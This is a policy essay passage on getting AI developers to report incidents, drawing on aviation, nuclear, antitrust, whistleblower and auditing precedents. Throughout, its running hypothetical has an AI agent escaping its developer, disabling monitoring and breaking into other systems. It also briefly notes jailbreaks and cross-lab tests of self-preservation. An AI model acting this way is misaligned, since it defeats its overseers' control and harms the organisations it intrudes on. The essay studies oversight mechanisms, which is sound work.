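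Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The pilots reported it to United's new anonymous reporting programme, and the airline warned its other pilots. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) adds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, also heard about the near miss, but that there was no established channel for warning other airlines. A warning might have prevented the crash, since half an hour before it, another crew that was unsure about a similar clearance asked the controller and got further instructions.

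The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, praised United's programme but regretted that the near miss had not led to an investigation and a wider warning. The air force and TWA itself had also told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase, and the NTSB concluded that the FAA had not responded to such concerns. A reporting channel between airlines could have passed United's warning to TWA's pilots, but it would not have made the FAA act.

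### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In 1975 the FAA started a reporting programme, then decided that people would report more freely to an agency that could not punish them. It turned to NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can file a report. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens next:

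1. The reporter fills in a form about an unsafe event or situation. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the form within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. If it describes a hazard that needs fixing, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts an organization that can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA.
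4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up anything confusing.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date and time, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy.
6. NASA removes any remaining identifying details, adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

Once NASA has returned the strip, only the reporter can prove who filed the report. The reporter may need that proof, because filing brings limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the reporter's licence if four conditions hold:

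- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the reporter in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The reporter filed within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

A pilot who has made a mistake therefore gains something by reporting it, even though nobody will learn who filed the report. Because of the words "or should have", a pilot also can't extend the deadline by not paying attention.

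The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for reporters' identities, and said in 2021 that NASA had never breached their confidentiality. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars the system's staff from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

NASA can only pass on a warning about a hazard, not order anyone to fix it, and responses vary. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport replied that the area met existing standards but agreed to enlarge a painted X. After another alert, about instructions to taxiing planes in Charlotte, the airport decided that a controller had simply made a mistake.

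### Why voluntary reports cannot give a rate

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first, 2,568 in March 1996, and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports.

Reports rose 22-fold between 1976 and 2023 because more people fly and more of them know about the system and trust it, not because flying became 22 times more dangerous. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, most likely because the pandemic grounded many flights. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports and mechanics filed 260, but these counts are little help in judging whether flying or maintenance causes more trouble.

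The FAA advises against using the reports to measure trends or to compare how common different events are. People choose whether to report, and many do not. Reports can also be wrong. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their plane dropped in turbulence. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports.

Voluntary reports cannot establish the rate of incidents per flight because they do not provide a reliable count of incidents. But a single report can show that a hazard exists, as United's did. A confidential system for AI incidents should therefore be designed to find flaws rather than produce statistics.

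The aviation system also has the advantage that its reporters are mostly individuals, which would be hard to copy. Pilots have reason to report because they want to protect their licences and would be on board in a crash, and they seldom lose anything when a competing airline learns from the report. An AI developer that warns its rivals helps companies that are trying to win its customers.

### Why rivals share too little

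Suppose a neutral body could guarantee that nobody would trace a report to Developer A. A's warning would save its rivals $50 million but would not change the one in ten chance that someone discovers the escape. Reporting would leave A slightly worse off, because it would take staff time and might teach rivals something about A's systems. A could instead stay silent and still receive its rivals' warnings, which economists call free-riding.

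Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that free-riding can stop firms from sharing even if they are not really rivals. In their model, two firms spend money to prevent computer break-ins, and neither profits when the other suffers one. In the simplest version, a firm's security depends on its own spending plus whatever part of the other firm's work it receives. Firm 1 then spends:

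x₁ = (x₁* − θ₂x₂*) / (1 − θ₁θ₂)

Here x₁* and x₂* are what the two firms would spend without sharing, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the fractions of their work that they share. Suppose x₁* and x₂* are both $10 million, and each firm can share either half of its work or none.

| | Firm 2 shares half | Firm 2 shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 shares half | Each spends $6.7 million | Firm 1 spends $10 million, Firm 2 spends $5 million |
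| Firm 1 shares nothing | Firm 1 spends $5 million, Firm 2 spends $10 million | Each spends $10 million |

Both firms are equally secure in all four cases, so each wants only to spend less. If Firm 2 shares, Firm 1 saves $1.7 million by keeping its own work secret, because Firm 2 then has to do more work itself and passes half of it on to Firm 1. If Firm 2 shares nothing, Firm 1 spends $10 million whether or not it shares. Sharing never lowers a firm's own costs, so even a small cost of preparing reports would stop both firms from sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when firms can choose freely, the only equilibrium is for neither to share.

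An enforced agreement would save each firm $3.3 million in this example. In the model, such agreements always cut total costs, but they do not always improve security. In one of the model's examples, a firm that receives another's information cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a break-in rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, but customers whose data it holds may not be. A duty to share AI incidents could similarly tempt developers to rely on each other's searches, which is another reason to require each developer to monitor its own systems.

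*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds competition for customers. In its model, two firms decide how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing can hurt a firm because news of its break-ins may leak and drive customers away. Sharing also helps the other firm, whose customers feel safer knowing that it learns from a competitor's mistakes. The other firm can then raise its price, which lets the firm that shared charge more too.

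In this model the firms share some information but never all of it. They share more when their products are close substitutes, because they then have more to gain from avoiding a price war. This is encouraging for AI, where customers can often switch between similar products. But the result holds only if sharing makes customers trust both firms more. If customers took a warning system as a sign that AI agents were dangerous, the firms in the model would share nothing.

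Leaks have hurt information-sharing schemes. CERT, a US government-sponsored centre, collected reports of software flaws. In January 2003 the security company NGSS cut ties with CERT, believing that it had passed NGSS's findings to outsiders, including potential competitors. The same year, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list.

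### Making it worthwhile to contribute

Kolt and colleagues propose reciprocity as one remedy. However, shutting out developers that do not contribute invites trivial reports and can harm the public. If a developer does not hear about a flaw because it contributed too little, its agents may break into somebody else's systems. An AI scheme could instead send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve extras, such as detailed analysis and testing tools, for developers that contribute.

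Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses that other members suffer, minus a fixed amount equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully. In the running example, A's silence costs its rivals $50 million, so the charge would raise A's expected cost of silence from $6 million to $56 million, and A would report. If everyone shared and invested as they should, the charges would average zero. But the organizers would have to measure every member's losses, and a member could exaggerate its own losses to raise its rivals' charges.

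The US nuclear industry found a more practical answer after an accident much like TWA 514. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, a plant of similar design, where a similar sequence led to a partial meltdown in March 1979.

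Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of equipment failures and other events from every US nuclear plant and sends out the lessons. It also inspects and grades each plant about every two years. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public.

Insurance makes it hard for a nuclear company to stay out of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Federal rules require plants to carry property insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. INPO's inspections matter as much as membership, because an inspector can find an event that a plant left out of its reports.

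A similar condition could change A's decision. Suppose A has a 10% chance of making a $200 million insurance claim, and its insurer can refuse the claim if it finds that A hid an earlier incident. If the insurer's investigators would uncover the escape, silence would cost A another $20 million on average, for a total of $26 million, which is more than the $20 million cost of reporting. But the largest AI developers may be rich enough to do without insurance, so the condition would work best if the law required them to carry it.

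INPO may also depend on conditions that AI lacks. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book about the institute, Joseph Rees argued that nuclear companies policed one another because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers have some of the same fear. But most nuclear utilities served separate regions when INPO began, so a utility could admit a failure to the others without losing customers to them.

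### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers have had a confidential channel of their own since March 2025, when members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The members taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers:

- vulnerabilities in AI models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards
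- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or tamper with it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks or the ability to act autonomously

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to design tests, improve safeguards or plan incident responses. This limits how much a developer loses by helping its rivals, as long as those rivals comply. A's escape would probably qualify, either as a vulnerability or as evidence of autonomy. But the Forum describes no penalty for a member that does not report such an event, so the agreement does little to prevent free-riding.

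Outsiders know very little about how members have used the agreement. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and credited the shared information with concrete improvements at member firms. It did not publish how many reports were sent, how many members sent them, or an example of a flaw that was fixed. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had said it was unclear how the agreement was being used in detail. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not among the six, systematically shared incident information with other companies.

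The events of 2026 give some reason for doubt. An OpenAI team noticed problematic behaviour in late May, but other developers found similar incidents in their own records only after OpenAI disclosed it publicly in July. OpenAI may have warned Forum members privately, but there is no public sign that any such warning led them to search.

Many people in the field seem to think better reporting channels are needed. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of making AI more secure. The respondents ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI.

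The Forum argues in its brief that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels like its own, and that a broad duty to report them could discourage sharing. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a forum can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Lawmakers could prevent this by starting the reporting deadline when a developer discovers an event, so that sharing it with rivals would create no new duty. The case for leaving near misses entirely to voluntary channels is weaker, because members are most likely to free-ride when nobody can tell what they have held back.

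### Public databases and the problem of small numbers

Outsiders have built public databases that do not need developers' cooperation. Anyone can submit a news story to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, and its editors group stories about the same event. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and sort incidents in the news. These databases name the companies involved, so customers and journalists can look up a developer's record. However, they contain few near misses, and their explanations of causes are only as good as those in the news stories.

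NASA's database, by contrast, contains many near misses and candid explanations but conceals who was involved. Anonymity would be much harder to preserve in an AI version because there are so few developers. A pilot who reports an error is one of thousands who file that month. If the Forum sent its six members an anonymous report, each recipient would know that it came from one of the other five. If the report mentioned a tool that only two of those five used, the recipient would have an even chance of guessing the source.

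The risk of being identified weakens any reward for reporting. Suppose a confidential report would reduce A's loss from $60 million to $40 million if the escape later became public. At a one in ten chance of discovery, the report would save A $2 million on average. If A would lose $20 million when people traced the report to it, A would file only if the chance of being traced were below 10%.

California's emergency office will face the same problem with its anonymized summaries of incident reports. If it received only three reports in a year, readers could probably match some of them to companies.

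The recipient could hide the source better by waiting until several developers had reported the same flaw, but the others would remain exposed in the meantime. It could also leave out technical details, but engineers may need them to fix the problem. For many flaws, a better option would be to send out a test instead of a report. For example, the recipient could ask every developer to check whether a particular kind of server lets agents reach the internet. Engineers could run the test without knowing whose agent had escaped.

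### Antitrust limits on sharing

US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who sue successfully can collect three times their losses. Sharing a technical warning is usually legal. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

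The antitrust risk grows if developers share their plans for unreleased models or agree on how to respond to a warning. If one developer tells its rivals about the flaw that let its agent escape, and each fixes it separately, this should be safe. But if they all agree to delay their new agents for three months while they fix it, they have agreed to limit what they sell, even if their motives are good.

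Companies have been accused of abusing safety cooperation before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology as a way to delay introducing it. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. A less obvious danger is that sharing may raise prices. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms gain from sharing partly by charging higher prices. When one firm joins first and commits to a level of sharing, both firms share more and earn higher profits, which Gal-Or and Ghose attribute to "tacit collusion".

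On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers may find it hard to win because US courts require evidence of an actual agreement, not just similar statements. But plaintiffs would look for that evidence in the records of any private meetings about safety, so even a weak case could make company lawyers wary of sharing information.

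Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for warnings like A's. It could confirm that developers may exchange technical details of flaws and incidents but should leave out prices, launch dates and business plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts exchanges of cyber threat information from antitrust law, but even if Congress renews it, it might not cover an escape that involved no cyberattack. If every developer needs to delay a product, a regulator with the legal power should order the delay so that the companies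 don't have to agree on it themselves.

### Confidentiality and public accountability

Supporters of confidential reporting argue that it brings out information nobody would otherwise hear. A pilot may tell NASA about being tired and misreading a chart, but is unlikely to tell the FAA or a newspaper. The public still benefits, because anyone can search the anonymized reports. The Forum argues similarly that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm.

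Critics reply that people exposed to a danger have a right to know who is responsible for it. In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the US nuclear regulator for safety reports that INPO had given it. The regulator refused, and in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and did not normally release them. The ruling protected candour within the industry, but it also kept people living near a nuclear plant from reading the industry's assessments of it.

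Transparency also has benefits that a private channel cannot provide. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, argues that transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust. TWA 514 also supports the critics, because the FAA had received private warnings about the phrase that misled the pilots, and public warnings might have been harder to ignore.

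Aviation handles this conflict by treating accidents and near misses differently. The NTSB investigates accidents and publishes its findings with the airline's name, while NASA keeps the sources of near-miss reports secret. AI regulators could do the same. If an agent enters another organization's systems or harms someone, the public should learn which developer was responsible. If a firewall stops the agent, the developer could report the attempt confidentially.

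Even for near misses, only the source needs to be secret. The body that runs the scheme could publish each warning once it was safe. An industry-wide check would then show which companies had ignored the warning, without revealing that it came from A.

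## Reports from rivals, victims and employees

People outside a developer's management often know about an incident too. The developer's engineers know what they saw, a company that its agent broke into may have records of the attack, and a rival may have encountered the same flaw. GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from the developers.

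In the running example, Developer A's escape has a one in ten chance of being discovered, and without a fine A reports it only if that chance is at least one in three. Suppose someone else also knows about the escape and will report it with probability s, independently of the other ways the news could get out. The total chance of discovery is then 1 − 0.9(1 − s), which reaches one in three when s is about 26%. A second source can therefore change A's decision even if that source is much more likely to stay quiet than to report.

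A second source also lets the recipient compare accounts. If A reports a break-in but leaves out the passwords its agent copied, the victim's logs may show that they were copied. A knows this, so it has a reason to report everything.

### Paying evaluators by comparing their answers

Capability reports are harder to compare, because two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and nobody may ever learn who was right. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed a payment rule for such cases, called peer prediction. They had product reviews and academic referees in mind, but the rule works for any two parties who judge the same thing separately.

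Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other can punish an honest warning. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous capability, and two evaluators each run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. If one evaluator's test finds the capability, there is still a 62% chance that the other's finds nothing, because most positive results are false alarms when the capability is this rare. An evaluator paid for agreement would therefore expect to earn more by reporting that the test found nothing.

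Under peer prediction, each evaluator reports only what its own test found. The organiser uses that report to calculate how likely the other evaluator is to report "yes" or "no". The first evaluator's score is the natural logarithm of the probability the organiser gave to the other's actual answer. Scores are always negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

Suppose one evaluator is the developer and the other is an outside laboratory. The model is as likely to be dangerous as not, and both tests are 80% accurate. The developer's test comes back positive, so the chance that the laboratory's will too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the developer reports "yes", the organiser predicts a "yes" from the laboratory with a probability of 0.68. If the developer lies and reports "no", the organiser predicts a "yes" with a probability of only 0.32. The developer's average scores are:

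Truth: 0.68 × ln 0.68 + 0.32 × ln 0.32 = −0.63

Lie: 0.68 × ln 0.32 + 0.32 × ln 0.68 = −0.90

Lying lowers the developer's score by 0.27 points. If the developer would gain $10 million by hiding the result, each point has to be worth about $37 million to make honesty pay. Miller and colleagues note that the organiser can scale up payments this way to outweigh a conflict of interest, and can add a fixed sum so that evaluators are willing to take part. Here the worst possible score is −1.14, so a fixed payment of $42 million would ensure that no evaluator lost money. An honest evaluator would then keep about $19 million on average for one answer.

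With three or more evaluators, the organiser can balance its budget by having each evaluator pay for another's score. Honest evaluators of equal skill then break even on average, but some will lose money in any given round. The organiser may therefore need to collect deposits first.

Each point has to be worth even more when dangerous models are rare. If one model in ten is dangerous, a truthful report after a positive test scores −0.666 and a false one scores −0.739. Because the gap is so small, each point would have to be worth about $138 million to deter lying.

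Collusion is a more serious weakness than cost. In the even-odds example, both evaluators could agree always to report "no", which they can do without running the tests. Each would then score ln 0.68 = −0.39 every time, which is better than the −0.63 they would average by reporting honestly. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, since a lone "yes" would score −1.14.

Miller and colleagues suggest countering collusion by choosing each evaluator's partner at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and occasionally sending in an outside expert. Balanced payments also mean evaluators cannot all profit from colluding. But a developer that saves $10 million by hiding the capability would still want to collude, and random pairing does little in a group of two or three.

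Peer prediction also goes wrong when the developer knows something that the organiser doesn't. If the developer knows that the laboratory spent only an afternoon on its test, it will expect a "no" whatever the truth is, and the payment rule gives it a reason to answer "no" as well. The organiser would have to ask about effort as well as results. It would also need to get the laboratory's answer directly, because an answer that the developer can edit is of little use for comparison. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets.

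A related method asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) gives high scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose a regulator asks engineers across the industry whether they have seen an agent disable its monitoring. They predict that 10% will answer "yes", but 20% do. A "yes" then scores ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 and a "no" scores ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12. An engineer who has seen it happen will tend to predict more "yes" answers than colleagues do, and so will expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. The truthful answer is therefore the best one even for people who think they are in a minority. The method works best with many respondents, so it suits a survey of engineers better than a poll of half a dozen companies.

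### When developers test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) describes the exercise as the first of its kind. The companies tested only models already on the market, and relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two models answered more often and got more wrong.

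Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved best and that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

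Each company published results that embarrassed the other, which is encouraging. But the exercise was a weak test of candour, because neither company had to reveal an unreleased model or an incident. Anyone with a paid account could have run similar tests on the same models, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

The results were also hard to compare. OpenAI had designed some of its tests around weaknesses in its own models, which probably made Claude look better. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Government testers in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes found similar problems when they tested the same model, and discussed how differences in method had affected their results. If two evaluators disagree, a regulator should check their methods before suspecting either of lying.

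The two companies nearly agreed to a more formal successor in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, gives some of the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

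Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two companies got as far as drafting contracts, but dropped the deal for reasons that are not public. Ehsan suggests two obstacles. One is distillation, since a rival with testing access could collect a stronger model's answers and train a cheaper model on them. The other is liability. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it that the model is dangerous, the warning becomes evidence against the company in court.

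In July 2026, Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, called for rival laboratories to review advanced models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). In September he proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Chinese companies test one another's models (Cooperativa.cl, *Elon Musk propuso "inmediato" testeo mutuo de seguridad* (2026)). He also acknowledged that a company that ignored a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability.

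The same month, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the work had been under way for several weeks. Such cooperation does not necessarily include testing each other's models.

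A rival has a stronger reason to find faults than an evaluator paid by the developer. It may also exaggerate them to win customers, or go easy on A in the hope that A will do the same in return, as in the "always no" agreement. Exaggeration is easier to solve, because a rival that claims A's model can break into a bank's network can hand over the transcript, and a third party can repeat the test. A report of no faults proves much less, so a regulator would do better to assign two rivals at random to each model and compare what they find.

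Cross-testing probably has to be compulsory to last. A developer that volunteers receives written warnings that plaintiffs can use later, which puts it at a disadvantage to developers that stay out. Ehsan argues that requiring everyone to take part would remove this disadvantage, but also warns that two dominant companies could certify each other and shut out smaller competitors.

### Leniency for the first to confess

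Competition authorities can get rivals to report each other. Members of a cartel, a group of firms that secretly fix prices, all know about the crime, and any of them can prove it. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first member to confess before an investigation begins. The others face full penalties, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

Suppose A and Developer B hired the same contractor to build their test environments, agents from both companies escaped through the same flaw, and neither company has reported it. If B reports, investigators will soon find A. In the earlier example of a safe harbour with no deadline, A preferred to wait because waiting cost $4.4 million on average, while reporting at once cost $8 million. If only the first company to report is protected, and A loses the full $80 million when B reports first, A should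 stop waiting once it thinks the chance of that is above about 5%. B can make the same calculation, which gives A more reason to fear that B will report first.

In laboratory experiments where the first cartel member to report got immunity, high fines deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of finding them by itself, because the members distrusted each other.

Evidence from real cartels is harder to interpret because researchers see only the cartels that authorities discover, as Harrington and Chang explain in *Birth and Death of Cartels* (2009). If discoveries fall under a leniency policy, the policy may have deterred cartels or helped them to hide. To address this, Nathan Miller modelled how discoveries should change over time in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). If leniency makes detection easier, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters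 new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level. Miller tested the model on every US cartel case over 20 years, and the results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. There is less evidence that the EU's first leniency programme, from 1996, made collusion harder.

Leniency has side effects too. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows that a firm in several cartels may confess to one of the less valuable ones to protect the others. Similarly, an AI developer could earn goodwill by reporting a minor flaw it shares with rivals while hiding a serious escape. An authority that gets used to confessions may also investigate less on its own, which would make it safer to stay silent.

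The race to confess works only where a rival knows about the same violation. In AI, this could happen in a few situations:

- Two developers use the same contractor or outside test laboratory, as in the example. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and a laboratory like that may have tested other companies' models in the same way.
- Agents from two developers use the same outside website, and each company finds traces of the other's agents when it investigates its own.
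- Several developers promise a government that they will limit or delay something, and secretly agree to break the promise. This is the closest to a cartel.

B's report is weaker evidence against A when the incident involves a flaw in widely used software. B may know that the flaw exists without knowing that A's agent escaped through it, so B's report would prompt an industry-wide check but would not prove that the escape happened.

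### Victims and whose agent it was

Most escapes by AI agents involve only one developer, so no rival can report them first. But if the agent got into someone else's systems, the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did in July.

A victim can expose A only if it notices the break-in and can tell whose agent was responsible. Suppose victims notice 50% of break-ins but can name the developer in only 20% of those. The chance of discovery is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. If better identification let victims name the developer in 70% of the break-ins they notice, the chance of discovery would rise to 35%. Silence would then cost A $21 million on average, and A would report even without a fine.

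*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which would link an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held responsible for them. A service would check the identity of the person or company, then attach it to the agent or to its actions. This would work somewhat like a licence plate, which the police can use to find a car's owner but other drivers can't. A related idea, the agent ID, would identify one running copy of an agent and link to facts about it, such as which tools it can use.

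Existing tools do only part of this. Many websites require an account, but the account may lead only to a pseudonym. A developer could label an agent's messages or add a hidden watermark, but Chan and colleagues note that people can remove labels and may be able to remove watermarks. Agent IDs will do little for victims until websites can recognize them.

An escaped agent is the hardest to identify because it may act through a stolen account or an ordinary server, and nothing forces it to show its ID. Websites could refuse traffic from unidentified agents, but they would first have to distinguish agents from people.

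For escapes, a regulator could instead ask every large developer to check its records of outgoing connections against the time of the break-in and the addresses it came from, which the victim would supply. A developer could still falsely deny that the agent was its own, but lying about logs it had to keep is much riskier than saying nothing.

### Employees and the case for rewards

When an agent disables its developer's monitoring and harms nobody outside the company, employees may be the only people who know. Suppose 20 people at developer A know about such an escape, and each has a 1.5% chance of telling a regulator. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.985²⁰, or about 26%, which is just enough to make A report the escape.

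Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has protected staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents at large AI developers. Their employers may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

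Like the law's reporting duty, these protections may not cover incidents such as OpenAI's July breach. State officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the breach, so an employee who had reported it could not easily have argued that the company was breaking the law by keeping quiet. To be protected, the employee would have had to show a catastrophic risk instead. Engineers outside safety roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not reports of conduct that is alarming yet legal.

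The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as current employees, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true. The AI Office opened an anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025.

Neither law pays people for coming forward, although doing so can end a career. In a 2010 study of large US corporate frauds by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 82% of the named employees who exposed a fraud claimed they were fired, pushed out or given different duties. AI engineers may also have a lot of money in company shares. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' vested equity if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company.

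The same study suggests that rewards help. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Health care companies do much of their business with the US government, which pays whistleblowers 15–30% of what it recovers from firms that cheat it. Other differences between the industries may explain part of the gap.

Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* reviews proposals to extend rewards to cartel cases by paying the first firm or manager to bring "hard information" about an undetected cartel. For AI incidents, a share of the fine would often be too small. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so an engineer promised 30% would get at most $300,000 and might lose a job and shares worth far more. A fixed reward paid from a levy on all large developers would avoid this problem.

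Rewards and protections could also lead A to tell fewer people about its incidents. If only five people know, each would need a 6% chance of talking to make a report about as likely as it would be with 20 people at 1.5%. That secrecy would slow repairs and keep warnings from engineers who need them. A duty to log every incident and tell the company's safety staff would limit the secrecy.

The other risk is malicious reports. An angry former employee could falsely claim that an AI had escaped, and a rival could send an anonymous tip to win A's customers. A reward that rises with the fine might tempt an engineer to let a small problem grow before reporting it. Requiring hard evidence and punishing deliberate lies would deter some malicious reports, and paying the same amount for early warnings would remove that incentive to wait.

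Regulators can also check a tip against the logs that A has to keep, which should weed out most false tips before a full investigation. Until they have checked, they should keep the accusation confidential, because A could lose customers over a false tip as easily as over a true one.

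## Auditors and instruments that do not depend on the developer

Rivals, victims and employees may never come forward, so a regulator may also want auditors who look for incidents before anyone complains. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. An experiment with factories in India tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors.

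### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its emissions. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the system worked badly. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, and some auditors reportedly charged as little as $200. Taking and analysing all the samples would usually have cost more than that, so some auditors probably made up their readings.

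The state had rules against this, but none of them changed who hired the auditors. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them followed new rules:

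- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, about $900, which covered the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these factories remeasured a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned up to 50% more than the least accurate ones.

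The colleges also remeasured some factories under the old system, where 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

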